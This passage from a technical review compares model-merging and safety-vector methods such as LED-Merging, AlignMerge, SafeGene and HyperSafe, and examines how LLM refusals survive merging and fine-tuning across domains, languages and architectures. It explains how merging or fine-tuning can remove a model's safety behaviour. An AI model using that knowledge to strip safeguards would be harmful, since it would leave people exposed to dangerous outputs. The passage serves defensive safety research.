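| Qwen-2.5-7B, medical | 73.20 | 79.50 | 75.10 | 14.2% | 11.1% | 14.4% |

TIES worked well for Llama-2 on mathematics. In the other seven cases, the merged model mostly reverted to its behavior before fine-tuning. It lost nearly all of the new skill and, in Llama-3.1 and both Qwen models, most of the extra safety from the refusal adapter. If TIES had discarded only the safety changes, the task skill should have survived. The result also can't be explained just by the longer vector dominating the merge, because the merged model should then have kept more of one adapter's effect than the other's.

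The result is odd because SafeMERGE leaves roughly half of the layers unmerged, and those layers should still contain some of the new skill. The software may be partly responsible, because trimming the two thin matrices of a LoRA update separately doesn't give the same result as trimming the update itself. Two of the TIES skill scores, 74.20 and 60.73, are identical to RESTA's scores for the same models and task, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Djuhera and colleagues left the cause for future work, and these results are weak evidence about TIES in general.

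### What a norm-matched merge would test

Choudhary and colleagues' proposal to scale the two updates to the same length is a norm-matched merge, since a vector's length is its norm. The matching can be done for the whole vector or layer by layer. For a safety vector v and a task vector τ, one would replace v by

v′ = v × ‖τ‖ / ‖v‖

and then run TIES as usual. Unlike the matched-data experiment, this changes the vector's length without retraining the model.

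Norm matching also separates the effect of a small safety vector from the effect of small entries within it. TIES trims each vector against its own entries, so rescaling a whole vector doesn't change which entries survive. If refusal returned after norm matching, the safety vector had been losing votes because its norm was small. If refusal didn't return, the trim might have removed entries it depends on, or refusal might be too fragile to survive the merge for some other reason. A second test could isolate the trim by removing the smallest entries from the safety vector, adding only the remaining entries to the shared ancestor, and measuring refusal.

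A fair comparison would also measure the effect of each rescaled vector alone, then how much of that effect the merge preserves. Matching the lengths of Gemma's two vectors would mean either shrinking the refusal update to about a quarter of its length, which would weaken refusal before any merging, or stretching the grading update to four or five times its length, which could break the model. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, even doubling Gemma's chat vector made the model collapse.

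The same experiment on the Llama-3 merges from *LED-Merging* would be more informative about safety in practice, because their refusals come from a developer's own alignment training. The models are public, so anyone could measure the lengths of the Instruct, mathematics and code vectors without any training. If the Instruct vector were the longest of the three, relative size could not explain why TIES was less safe there.

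## Which merging methods build safety in?

Plain averaging, TIES and DARE don't measure safety, so whether the merged model still refuses harmful requests depends on the parent models and the merge settings. Other methods use safety data during the merge. Hammoud and colleagues use it to decide how much of each parent to include, while LED-Merging uses it to decide which weight changes each parent contributes. AlignMerge uses it to find directions in which the merged model should move as little as possible.

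### Tuning the mixture on safety data

A data-aware merger tests candidate mixtures on examples and adjusts the mixing weights to improve the score. Evolutionary merging, for instance, builds many mixtures, keeps the best, varies them slightly and repeats. Like the greedy method on the small Qwen experts, this kind of search can remove refusals if the examples test only task skill.

Hammoud and colleagues first generate synthetic data, part of it about safety and part about the parents' special subjects. They then let an existing data-aware merger optimize on both parts, so refusal counts as one more skill. In simplified form, the merger looks for mixing weights αᵢ that give the model θ₀ + Σ αᵢτᵢ the lowest value of

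(error on safety data) + (error on subject data)

Roy and colleagues describe the method with a similar formula but leave out the subject data. Without that data, the search could do well by keeping only the safest parent.

When each parent gets a single mixing weight, the search can reduce an unsafe parent's share but cannot separate its skill from its damage to safety. In the earlier example, averaging two parents with safety losses of 0.9 and 0.3 equally gave a loss of 0.6, above the 0.5 at which the model stops refusing. Giving the first parent a share of 0.3 lowers the loss to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48, so the model refuses again, but it now has only 30% of that parent's weight change. This is worthwhile only if most of the skill survives at that strength.

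The result also depends on what the synthetic data covers, as Roy and colleagues point out. Subject questions discourage a mixture that refuses ordinary requests, but they do little to discourage one that refuses harmless requests that sound alarming, unless the data includes such requests.

### How LED-Merging picks weights

LED-Merging, by Ma, Liu and colleagues, works on individual weights, which they call neurons. The name stands for location, election and disjoint merging. In the location step, each weight gets a score on a set of questions and answers for one task:

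score = average of |θ × ∂L/∂θ|

where θ is the weight and L is the negative log-probability of the right answer. A weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.2 scores 0.1, which is roughly how much the error would change if the weight were zero. SafePatching uses the same score.

The method computes this score in both the fine-tuned model and the base model. The election step keeps a weight only if its score is in the top fraction r in both models. The disjoint step then removes any weight elected for more than one task. The merged model is the base model plus the remaining entries of each task vector, multiplied by that vector's scaling coefficient.

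The example below reuses the two task vectors from the TIES example, in thousandths. Each ranking keeps three of the five weights. The rankings are invented.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety vector | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.05 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Mathematics vector | 2.0 | −1.6 | 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Important for safety, aligned model | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
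| Important for safety, base model | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Important for mathematics, mathematics model | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Important for mathematics, base model | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Merged change | 0 | −1.6 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The tiny safety change at weight 3 survives because the method ignores the size of changes when it selects weights. But it also gives safety no priority. Both tasks elected weight 1, so the method returns that weight to its value in the base model, which has had no safety training. The method also scores the importance of each weight rather than the importance of its change, so it can elect an important weight that fine-tuning barely moved.

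The disjoint step can remove much of what each task selects. Suppose the election removes nothing and the tasks' selections overlap only by chance. If safety and mathematics each select 40% of the weights, each keeps 24%, and the other 52% of the weights return to their base values. If mathematics selects 90% instead, safety keeps only 4%. Both settings are within the ranges that Ma, Liu and colleagues searched. They report substantial overlap between the two selections, so each task probably keeps even less than this.

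### LED-Merging's safety and task skill

Ma, Liu and colleagues tested LED-Merging on the same merges as task arithmetic, TIES and two other methods that ignore safety. Model Stock averages the parents' weights layer by layer, and Model Breadcrumbs drops some entries in each task vector. The table shows harmful response rates on HarmBench for the five merges that included a mathematics model.

| Merge | Harmful, instruct parent | Harmful, mathematics parent | Harmful, LED-Merging | GSM8K, instruct parent | GSM8K, mathematics parent | GSM8K, LED-Merging |
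|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, mathematics | 21.50% | 42.00% | 21.00% | 81.05 | 79.00 | 49.89 |
| Llama-3-8B, mathematics and code | 21.50% | 42.00% | 20.75% | 81.05 | 79.00 | 52.39 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 54.75% | 46.00% | 16.00% | 50.19 | 75.36 | 50.34 |
| WizardLM-13B, mathematics | 28.25% | 45.75% | 13.75% | 52.16 | 64.22 | 43.97 |
| WizardLM-13B, mathematics and code | 28.25% | 45.75% | 4.00% | 52.16 | 64.22 | 46.40 |

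Every merge answered fewer harmful requests than either parent shown, and on SORRY-Bench all also did better than the instruct parent. On Mistral, LED-Merging cut the harmful response rate to 16%, compared with 55.75% for task arithmetic.

The merges did less well on mathematics. The Mistral merge solved 50.34% of the GSM8K problems, practically the same as the instruct parent's 50.19%, so it kept less than 1% of the mathematics parent's 25-point advantage. On MATH, a harder test, it kept about a quarter of the advantage. The WizardLM merges scored below both parents on GSM8K.

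On Llama-3, every method's merge with the mathematics model scored far below both parent models on GSM8K. The best merge, from Model Stock, scored 59.67%, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct alone scored 81.05%. The Instruct model also answered about as many HarmBench requests as the LED-Merging model, so a user who wanted mathematics had no reason to merge. The LED-Merging model's one clear advantage over the Instruct model was on SORRY-Bench, where it answered 11.33% of the requests and the Instruct model answered 18.67%.

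The failure on Llama-3 is probably not specific to LED-Merging. Thakkar and colleagues' recipe also made a Qwen mathematics expert worse at mathematics. The mathematics models here had their own instruction training, so each merge combined two learned ways of reading prompts and formatting answers. Besides the model that repeated its instructions, some merges gave the same answer over and over, which is consistent with a conflict between the two.

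### The claim of 95% preserved utility

In their abstract, Ma, Liu and colleagues report a 31.4% drop in harmful responses on Llama-3-8B-Instruct "while preserving 95% of utility performance", and give a GSM8K score of 52.39% as an example of the preserved utility. But the drop comes from the merge with the code model, and that merge has no GSM8K score. A different merge scored 52.39%, and it answered 20.75% of the harmful requests, only 3.5% fewer in relative terms than the Instruct model. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the 52.39% as preserving 66.3% of the mathematics model's capability.

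The table below divides each LED-Merging score by the score of the relevant specialist parent. HumanEvalPack, like MBPP, is a programming test.

| Test | Llama-3, two models | Llama-3, three models | Mistral, two models | WizardLM, two models | WizardLM, three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 63% | 66% | 67% | 68% | 72% |
| MATH | 44% | 41% | 52% | 29% | 42% |
| MBPP | 140% | 133% | – | 148% | 104% |
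| HumanEvalPack | 89% | 86% | – | 70% | 78% |

The 95% figure holds only for MBPP, and the average of all 18 entries is 77%. The MBPP baseline is also doubtful because Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 1.00%, which is implausible for a model that solves 81% of GSM8K. Some models probably lost points for how they formatted their answers. Even the Mistral merge's 67% on GSM8K overstates the benefit of merging, since the instruct parent already had 67% without it.

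When Llama-3 was merged with only the code model, LED-Merging did best. Its merged model answered 14.75% of the HarmBench requests and scored 47.2 on MBPP and 37.80 on HumanEvalPack. Model Stock came close, with 17.25%, 47.00 and 39.02, and needed neither safety data nor gradients. On WizardLM's code merge, however, Model Stock produced a model that could no longer follow instructions.

### Where the safety gain comes from

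Ma, Liu and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on Mistral-7B:

| Version | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 16.00% | 24.22% | 50.34 | 14.20 |
| Weights elected by both tasks kept | 63.00% | 85.33% | 72.93 | 23.18 |
| Ranking in the fine-tuned model only | 58.00% | 83.77% | 54.13 | 13.12 |
| Ranking in the base model only | 35.25% | 47.33% | 50.64 | 13.30 |

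Without the disjoint step, the merged model was nearly as good at mathematics as its specialist parent but more harmful than either parent. With the step, it was much safer but lost almost all of its new mathematical skill. The paper interprets this as evidence that the safety and mathematics changes conflict. The result also suggests that the contested weights hold most of what the mathematics model learned, and that resetting them to their base-model values removes it.

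Other settings also traded safety against GSM8K performance. Keeping only 10% of the weights for safety lowered the harmful response rate to 7.75%, but also lowered the GSM8K score to 42.38%. The highest GSM8K score in the paper's sweep of selection shares was 53.68%, with a harmful response rate above 25%. The paper's preferred scaling coefficients gave a harmful response rate of 11% and a GSM8K score of 49.66%.

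It isn't clear why the merged models are safer than both parents, since the method adds no new safety training. The selection may isolate the part of the chat vector that matters for refusal. Alternatively, resetting many weights to their base values may make the model less likely to follow instructions in general, including harmful ones. The GSM8K scores show that the Mistral merge still works, but they don't rule out a smaller decline in instruction-following. Testing the merges on harmless requests that sound dangerous would help distinguish these explanations, but Ma, Liu and colleagues didn't run that test.

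### AlignMerge's objective

AlignMerge treats merging as an optimization problem around an aligned model. Let δ be the merged weights minus the aligned weights, and Δₖ the weights of expert k minus the aligned weights. Roy and colleagues choose δ to minimize

Σₖ αₖ ‖δ − Δₖ‖²_G + μ ‖P_A δ‖²_F + ν [max(0, A_min − A(θ_aligned + δ))]²

The terms measure distance from the experts, movement in safety-sensitive directions, and any shortfall in an alignment score. The αₖ are mixing weights that sum to one, and μ and ν set the strength of the two penalties.

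The distance term uses the Fisher information matrix G, which records how strongly the model's predictions react to changes in its weights. ‖x‖²_G means xᵀGx. If G has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, moving the first weight costs nine times as much as moving the second weight equally far. By itself, though, this term gives an ordinary weighted average. Setting its derivative to zero gives

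2G(δ − Σₖ αₖΔₖ) = 0, so δ = Σₖ αₖΔₖ

and G drops out. Roy and colleagues present the term as a departure from ordinary averaging, but G affects the answer only once the penalties are added.

Each expert's mixing weight αₖ is proportional to exp(γA(θₖ)), so experts with better alignment scores A(θₖ) get more weight. The reported scores are 0.78 for a safety-trained Llama-3 model and 0.55 and 0.57 for two experts. With these scores, the safety model would get 38% of the weight at γ = 1 and 82% at γ = 10.

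The second term, which Roy and colleagues call an alignment shield, uses another Fisher matrix, F, computed on safety prompts and answers. P_A projects onto the few directions in which F is largest. Suppose the experts want to move by d along one such direction, where G has the value g and F has the value f. The best compromise between the distance term and the shield is

δ = d × g / (g + μf)

With g = 9 and f = 4, the merge keeps 69% of the movement when μ = 1 and 18% when μ = 10. Where f is zero, the merge keeps all of the movement. Unlike LED-Merging, which either keeps or resets a change, the shield can keep part of it.

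Because the penalty squares the movement, it penalises steps towards and away from safety equally. It therefore keeps the merged model's safety close to the aligned model's, but also resists the improvements that a safer expert could bring. The method treats directions outside P_A as harmless, though Roy and colleagues acknowledge that a merge could still lose safety through them.

The budget term is zero when the alignment score A is at or above the target A_min. Below the target, it equals the square of the shortfall. The target is a fraction ρ of the aligned model's score, with ρ at most 1. If the aligned model scores 0.90 and ρ is 0.95, the target is 0.855, and the penalty for a merge that scores 0.84 is 0.015² = 0.000225.

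For A they use the Alignment Quality Index (AQI), which measures how cleanly a model's internal activations separate safe from unsafe examples. It rises when the two groups are far apart and each is compact. AQI doesn't depend on how the model samples its answers, but it is only a proxy for refusal, because a model could separate harmful requests from harmless ones internally and still answer both.

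### What AlignMerge achieved

Roy and colleagues merged an instruction-tuned model, a safety-trained model and one or two experts in each of five model families: Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2, Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2. These are the results for Llama-3. One baseline is Hammoud and colleagues' method, which they call MergeAlign after its code repository.

| Model | AQI | Toxic answers | Judge's alignment score | Instruction following | Reasoning |
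|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.62 | 18.4% | 7.4 | 78.2 | 73.5 |
| Safety-trained model | 0.78 | 6.1% | 8.3 | 74.6 | 69.2 |
| Better expert | 0.57 | 24.1% | 7.1 | 83.1 | 80.3 |
| Plain average | 0.59 | 22.7% | 7.0 | 82.0 | 78.4 |
| TIES | 0.67 | 17.6% | 7.6 | 81.5 | 78.2 |
| SafeMERGE | 0.72 | 11.8% | 7.9 | 80.9 | 77.4 |
| Hammoud and colleagues | 0.73 | 10.5% | 8.0 | 81.2 | 78.0 |
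| AlignMerge | 0.77 | 8.3% | 8.4 | 82.0 | 79.6 |
| AlignMerge without the shield | 0.70 | 14.7% | 7.7 | 82.6 | 79.1 |
| AlignMerge without the budget | 0.71 | 13.9% | 7.8 | 82.3 | 79.0 |

AlignMerge had the best safety scores of any merge. Its skill scores were within about a point of the better expert's but did not match or exceed them, contrary to the abstract's claim. On average across the other four model families, 8.9% of its answers were toxic, compared with 11.1% for Hammoud and colleagues' method and 23.4% for the plain average. Optimizing the mixture on safety data removed about half of the plain average's toxic answers and lowered reasoning scores by less than a point, both on Llama-3 and on the other families.

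Several reported numbers do not fit the formulas. The budget cannot exceed the instruction-tuned model's AQI of 0.62. The version without the budget term already scored 0.71, so the term would have been zero and adding it should have changed nothing. Yet AQI rose to 0.77 and toxic answers fell from 13.9% to 8.3%. The experiments may have used a higher target than the formula allows, or a different version of the score.

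The geometric measurements have a similar problem. Roy and colleagues report how far each model moved from the instruction-tuned one in the safety-sensitive directions. They list the plain average at 0.31, although none of its parents moved more than 0.27 and an average cannot move further than its furthest parent. They also give the instruction-tuned model a distance term of zero, which the formula allows only if every expert is identical to it.

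The comparison with SafeMERGE is uncertain too. Roy and colleagues say the method takes the plain cosine between the task and safety updates and replaces any layer that fails the test. Djuhera and colleagues, who introduced SafeMERGE, used a different score and averaged the two updates. If Roy and colleagues ran their experiments as described, they tested a different method from the original SafeMERGE.

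AlignMerge's lead over the simpler methods needs independent confirmation because of these inconsistencies, though they don't show that it fails. The main comparison also measures toxicity, which is weak evidence of whether a model refuses a politely worded request for something dangerous. The tests mostly use single English prompts.

### Merging for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

The same approach can apply to alignment training itself. A developer usually wants a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, but the training data for these goals can conflict. The developer can mix all the data and train a single model, or train a separate model for each goal and merge them. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) uses the second option to balance the three goals.

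Merging makes the balance easy to change, because a developer can adjust the mixing weights without training again. Mixing data requires a new training run for each balance, but the model learns all the goals together and can learn when each applies. Song and Zheng describe a related method, Personalized Soups, which lets users merge models to suit their own preferences. If one of those models was trained for harmlessness, a user can also reduce its weight.

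Merging can preserve one safety skill and lose another. In the Gemma merges of Choudhary and colleagues, refusal survived but harm grading collapsed. They suggest trying LED-Merging on that pair because it ignores vector size, which would stop the longer refusal vector from overriding the grading vector. But the refusal and grading models relied on many of the same attention heads, so LED-Merging's disjoint step might reset many of the weights that grading depends on.

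### What each method needs

| Method | Safety data | Gradients | Safe model | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammoud and colleagues | Synthetic safety examples, plus examples for each subject | Depends on the merger | A parent that refuses | Mixing weights, which the merger finds |
| LED-Merging | Questions with answers, plus the same for each skill | For the base model and every parent | An aligned parent | A selection share and a scaling coefficient for each parent |
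| AlignMerge | Safe and unsafe examples | For both Fisher matrices and the optimization | An aligned model, plus a safer one in the experiments | γ, ρ, two penalty strengths and the number of protected directions |

Ma, Liu and colleagues criticize earlier safety-aware merging for needing labeled data and extra training. Their method, LED-Merging, avoids the training but still needs questions with answers for every task. It also needs a search over its settings, which they ran on HarmBench and GSM8K, the same tests they used for the headline results. Choosing the settings on separate questions would show how much of the gain carries over to questions not used in the search.

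AlignMerge is closer to a short training run than to a merge. Roy and colleagues suggest about 2,000 gradient samples and 64 protected directions, and optimize δ with the usual training methods. They put the total compute at 1.3 to 1.8 times that of a plain merge, which seems low because a plain merge computes no gradients. They expect developers to spread the computation by reusing the Fisher matrices and the score across many merges, but recommend recomputing them if the safety training changes substantially.

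The alternative that needs the fewest resources is adding the chat vector, as in MergeAlign, which requires no safety data or gradients. Ma, Liu and colleagues' task arithmetic baseline is the same operation when its coefficients are 1, and it did badly on mathematics and code. Adding the chat vector did much better in medicine and finance, where neither they nor Roy and colleagues tested their own methods. Medicine would be a demanding test because safety there goes beyond refusal to include factual accuracy and appropriate expression of uncertainty, according to Song and Zheng, who consider merging that preserves these an open problem.

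## Does one safety vector work on many models?

A safety vector saves work over brief retraining only if it can be reused on other models. Those models may differ in fine-tuning, users' language, version, size, or architecture. There is good evidence that a vector can be reused across fine-tunes of the same aligned model, but the evidence weakens as the models become less similar.

### Fine-tunes of one aligned model

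Bhardwaj and colleagues lowered the harmful response rate in all five domains with the same vector. Djuhera and colleagues reused each aligned model's refusal adapter on models fine-tuned for mathematics, medicine and telecommunications. The three telecommunications datasets are full of technical standards, tables and formulas. They report that the adapter also restored safety in the telecommunications models and kept most of their new skill.

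Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety by very different amounts, and a reusable safety vector has to work across that range. In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on many datasets with the same LoRA recipe. Before fine-tuning, the model answered 0.2% of AdvBench's harmful requests. The rate was 0.8% after training on news classification and 85.6% after training on OpenHermes, a set of general instructions. A correction strong enough for the OpenHermes model would probably be far too strong for the news classifier.

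### SafeGene

Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, address this by reusing one safety adapter and adjusting how strongly it acts on each layer. The method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the aligned model on 320 harmful examples to weaken its refusals. Freeze the copy and train a LoRA adapter that makes it behave like the aligned model again. The training covers safe answers to harmful requests, the aligned model's word probabilities on those requests, and normal answers to harmless ones.
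2. Run harmful and harmless text through the copy with its adapter, and measure the average size of each layer's activations. Score each layer by its average on harmful text minus γ times its average on harmless text, where γ is a chosen penalty. Keep the adapter's changes in the 70% of layers with the highest scores.
3. Add those changes to a fine-tuned model, with one strength α for each layer:

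W_repaired = W_fine-tuned + αBA

Every strength α starts at 1. The researchers train only these strengths, using 64 harmful requests from a general safety dataset and 64 ordinary examples from the model's own task. A penalty on (α − 1)² keeps the strengths near 1, and a smaller penalty on |α| shrinks those that contribute little.

They made a separate adapter for each of five aligned models and used it on four versions of that model, each fine-tuned for a different task. The tasks were sorting news by topic, judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. The harmful response rates below are averages over the four tasks and three sets of harmful requests.

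| Model | Harmful, original | Harmful, fine-tuned | Harmful, SafeGene | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, SafeGene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 42.9% | 32.5% | 90.78 | 90.99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 51.0% | 29.5% | 87.37 | 87.07 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6% | 41.9% | 32.6% | 87.79 | 87.47 |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1% | 23.7% | 11.9% | 93.42 | 94.78 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 40.2% | 35.8% | 90.96 | 90.28 |

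SafeGene lowered the rate in every model with almost no loss of accuracy. Fine-tuning had done almost no damage to GLM-4-9B, so the improvement there came from added safety training rather than from restoring lost safety.

The rates are high even for the original models, probably in part because of the judge. A second judge, Qwen3.5-Flash, graded a sample of 2,400 answers from the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B models and counted 80 harmful answers before the repair (3.3%) and 11 after (0.5%). The main judge's rates for the same models were 42.9% and 32.5%. Both judges' rates fell after the SafeGene repair, but the main judge's were more than ten times as high as the second judge's.

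To test the third step, the researchers also left every α at 1, which makes the adapter the same safety vector for all four tasks. The harmful response rates here are for Qwen2.5-7B on BeaverTails.

| Task | Harmful, fine-tuned | Harmful, fixed strength | Harmful, adjusted strength | Accuracy, fixed | Accuracy, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 50.61% | 35.26% | 34.28% | 90.36 | 90.91 |
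| Sentiment | 56.43% | 36.35% | 34.85% | 95.64 | 96.56 |
| Sentence pairs | 43.39% | 36.47% | 35.03% | 88.55 | 88.61 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 47.89% | 35.72% | 34.16% | 87.22 | 87.86 |

The adjustment lowered the rate by only 1.0 to 1.6 points. The fixed adapter accounts for about nine tenths of the total improvement, which is good evidence that one correction can work on several fine-tuned models. The fixed adapter also did better than SafeMERGE, which averaged 40.67% on the same models and test.

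However, the four tasks are quite similar. Each used 9,000 examples and taught the model to reply with a short label, so they vary less than RESTA's mix of languages, code and mathematics. Wang, Kou and colleagues say that over-refusal still needs to be checked.

### Do different domains need different corrections?

Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) argue in *You Snooze, You Lose* that no fixed vector can serve every domain. They trained two LoRA adapters in each of eight professional domains, including medicine, law and chemistry, one on domain data alone and the other on the same data with safety examples mixed in. Subtracting the domain-only adapter from the safety-trained one gives the safety correction for that domain. The corrections for different domains were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.028. At that cosine, if the medical and legal corrections are equally long,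 adding the medical one to the domain-only legal adapter covers only about 3% of the distance to the safety-trained legal adapter.

The medical correction might still work on the legal adapter. In the earlier example of a model that refuses when two weights add up to at least 1, raising either weight restores refusal, yet the two changes are perpendicular. Training finds one way to make each adapter safe, and others may exist. A more direct test would be to add one domain's correction to another domain's adapter and count refusals. SafeGene's fixed adapter passed a test of this kind, but on models that had already been safety-trained, whereas Arazzi and colleagues started from pretrained models with no refusals to restore.

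NeWTral trains a network that takes an unsafe adapter's weights and outputs a corrected version. The network produces a different correction for each adapter, but needs no safety data once trained. Across seven base models, it cut the average harmful response rate from about 70% to 13%. The corrected models' answers to harmless questions were about 88% similar to those of the uncorrected models.

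The researchers also trained the network without adapters from one domain, then tested it on that domain. For the three held-out domains, this raised the harmful response rate by only 0.7 to 6.7 points, depending on the model. The corrections must therefore share something across domains that the network can use, even though they point in different directions.

Methods that rely on a single reference difference did much worse in the same study. CSULoRA, which shrinks parts of an adapter according to the difference between the aligned and base models, cut the harmful response rate of instruction-tuned models from 54.14% to 43.63%. This only weakly supports the claim about fixed vectors, because CSULoRA shrinks the adapter without adding anything to it.

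### HyperSafe's separate classifier for each model

HyperSafe makes a new safeguard for every fine-tuned model without changing the model's weights. It runs 50 prompts from the model's task through the model and averages the activations at each layer. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, turns these averages into a side network about 3% to 4% of the model's size. The side network uses the model's activations to classify each request as harmful or harmless. Harmful requests get a refusal, and the fine-tuned model answers the rest.

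Aliev and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on 18 fine-tuned models and tested it on models fine-tuned on other datasets. On Llama-3-8B, the average harmful response rate on BeaverTails fell from 22.4% to 0.1%, below the aligned model's 4.0%. Average accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.5%, but two tasks lost more than three points. They also tried fine-tuning each model on a single safety example, which cut the harmful response rate to 0.7% but lowered average accuracy to 54.0%. Brief retraining can therefore reduce accuracy much more than the results of Guo and colleagues suggest.

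The HyperSafe results don't show whether every fine-tuned model needs its own correction, because Aliev and colleagues never tested one side network shared by all the tasks. They did find that four side networks made for LoRA models also worked on fully fine-tuned models trained on the same data, with harmful response rates of at most 0.1%. HyperSafe missed no AdvBench requests, while Llama Guard 4, a general classifier, missed 6.5%. That comparison doesn't settle the question either, because the two classifiers differ in their training data as well as in whether they are fitted to a particular model.

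One safety vector could therefore plausibly work across the fine-tunes of a single model, with its strength chosen separately for each. All three methods still need a new adapter or network for every base model.

### Across languages

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested whether a vector made from English questions also restores refusals in Chinese and Vietnamese. A language model translated CatQA, and a fluent speaker corrected the result. The researchers tested the Llama-2 models fine-tuned on Chinese and on English Alpaca. The table averages the two models' results and includes those on the English questions for comparison. The last column shows what share of the rise above the original model's rate the vector removed.

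| Test language | Fine-tuning | Original | Fine-tuned | With RESTA | Damage undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | LoRA | 2.18% | 34.62% | 14.26% | 63% |
| English | Full | 2.18% | 31.43% | 8.24% | 79% |
| Vietnamese | LoRA | 10.20% | 53.59% | 27.39% | 60% |
| Vietnamese | Full | 10.20% | 45.46% | 24.09% | 61% |
| Chinese | LoRA | 15.32% | 55.13% | 37.78% | 44% |
| Chinese | Full | 15.32% | 51.93% | 27.39% | 67% |

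After LoRA fine-tuning, the vector lowered the Vietnamese rate from 53.59% to 27.39%, still far above the original 10.20%. The vector undid nearly as large a share of the damage in Vietnamese as in English. The repaired models were much less safe in Vietnamese than in English mainly because they had been much less safe before the repair. In Chinese, the vector undid less than half of the damage after LoRA.

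One of these rows probably contains a copying error. The repaired rates for Chinese after full fine-tuning are identical to those for Vietnamese after LoRA, both on average and for each of the two models (25.27% and 29.51%). The reductions that Bhardwaj and colleagues give in their text match both rows, so they do not show which one is correct.

Llama-2's own safety training also worked less well outside English. The original model answered five to seven times as many harmful questions in Vietnamese and Chinese as in English, and a vector made by removing that training may have the same weakness. A larger coefficient might help. All these results use γ = 0.5, and in the earlier sweep γ = 1 brought the Chinese Alpaca model back to about its original safety. Making the vector from unsafe copies trained on harmful answers in Chinese or Vietnamese would test whether the language of the data matters.

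The chat vector is a more hopeful example. In Huang and colleagues' tests, it removed most of the unsafe answers to Chinese prompts, though it also shifted the models towards English.

### Across versions and sizes

An old vector may still fit a new version if the developer continued training the old weights, as with the Chinese Llama-2 models. If the developer started again from random weights, the two versions have no shared ancestor.

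In *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) copied task vectors between two image models with the same architecture but trained on different image datasets. Average accuracy on eight classification tasks fell from 62.19% without the copied vectors to 54.24% with them. The two models grouped images in similar ways, but their activations had a very low cosine similarity, so they had learned similar concepts but represented them in different coordinates.

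A different kind of vector did transfer between model sizes in *Turning the Spell Around* (2025), whose method extracts a safety direction from a model's activations and uses it to edit the weights. The direction has one number for each dimension of the activations, so two models can exchange directions if their activations have the same number of dimensions. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct meet this condition, and each did better on safety tests with the other's direction. The smaller model gained more from the larger one's direction than from its own.

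This is surprising if separately trained models use different coordinates. The two Qwen models may share some coordinates, or edits in many directions may improve safety. Repeating the edit with a random vector of the same length would distinguish these explanations.

### Across architectures

Weight differences cannot be copied directly between architectures because the matrices have different shapes. A 4,096 by 4,096 change cannot be added to a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix. Padding the change with zeros makes the addition possible, but the two models' coordinates still do not match.

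Son and colleagues derive a way to translate the vector from how training changes a layer. For a plain linear layer, each step of gradient descent changes the weights by −ηgᵀx, where x is the row of activations entering the layer, g is the slope of the error with respect to its outputs, and η is the learning rate. The task vector is the sum of these steps:

τ = −Σ ηgᵀx

Its columns therefore use the coordinates of the layer's inputs, and its rows use those of its outputs. To move τ from model A to model B, both have to be translated:

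τ_B = R_outᵀ τ_A R_in

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and fine-tuning model A strengthened the link from input 1 to output 1 by 0.3. If model B stores those input and output features in position 2 instead, copying the vector unchanged strengthens a link between unrelated features. Swapping the vector's two input positions and its two output positions moves the 0.3 to the link from input 2 to output 2, which connects the same features in model B.

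The researchers' method, BiCo, estimates R_in and R_out by running the same few examples through both pretrained models. It chooses the rotation that best maps A's activations onto B's, and a second that best maps A's slopes onto B's. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) introduced an earlier method, THESEUS, which matches the activations on both sides of each layer. The table shows average accuracy on the eight image tasks.

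| Target model compared with the source | Unchanged | Copied vector | THESEUS | BiCo | Fine-tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, other pretraining data | 62.19 | 54.24 | 68.88 | 80.00 | 92.88 |
| Wider | 57.66 | 53.75 | 61.47 | 76.54 | 92.90 |
| Wider and deeper | 72.96 | 73.00 | 74.95 | 83.18 | 94.74 |

Son and colleagues give 70.29 for the unchanged model in the last row, which does not match its eight scores, so the table shows the mean of those scores instead. BiCo recovers roughly half of the gain from direct fine-tuning, and somewhat more when the designs match. On language tasks, moving vectors from a 3-billion-parameter T5 model to the smaller T5-Large raised accuracy from 71.10% to 76.11%, compared with 86.84% for direct fine-tuning.

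In *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, Park and Cho (2026) transfer the effect of fine-tuning between models without translating weights. They record how fine-tuning changes the similarity between a fixed set of images and a fixed set of text prompts, which gives a table of the same shape for every model. They then edit the target model to reproduce those changes. When a target model was given two tasks learned by two other models, it achieved 80% and 74% of the gain it got from its own tables.

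These experiments mainly test recognition and classification of images, text and sound. Refusal may be harder to transfer, because a small error could leave a model that refuses blunt requests but answers disguised ones. BiCo also needs examples of the task, which for refusal would mean harmful requests paired with refusals. Anyone who has those could train a refusal adapter directly on the target model, so transferring a safety vector would be useful only if it worked better than that.

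*Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) transfers safety directions between the internal representations of image generators, not between the weights of language models. It learns the mapping between two models by running both on harmless prompts, so only the source model needs unsafe examples. A similar method for language models could have an advantage over retraining.

### The size and age of the models tested

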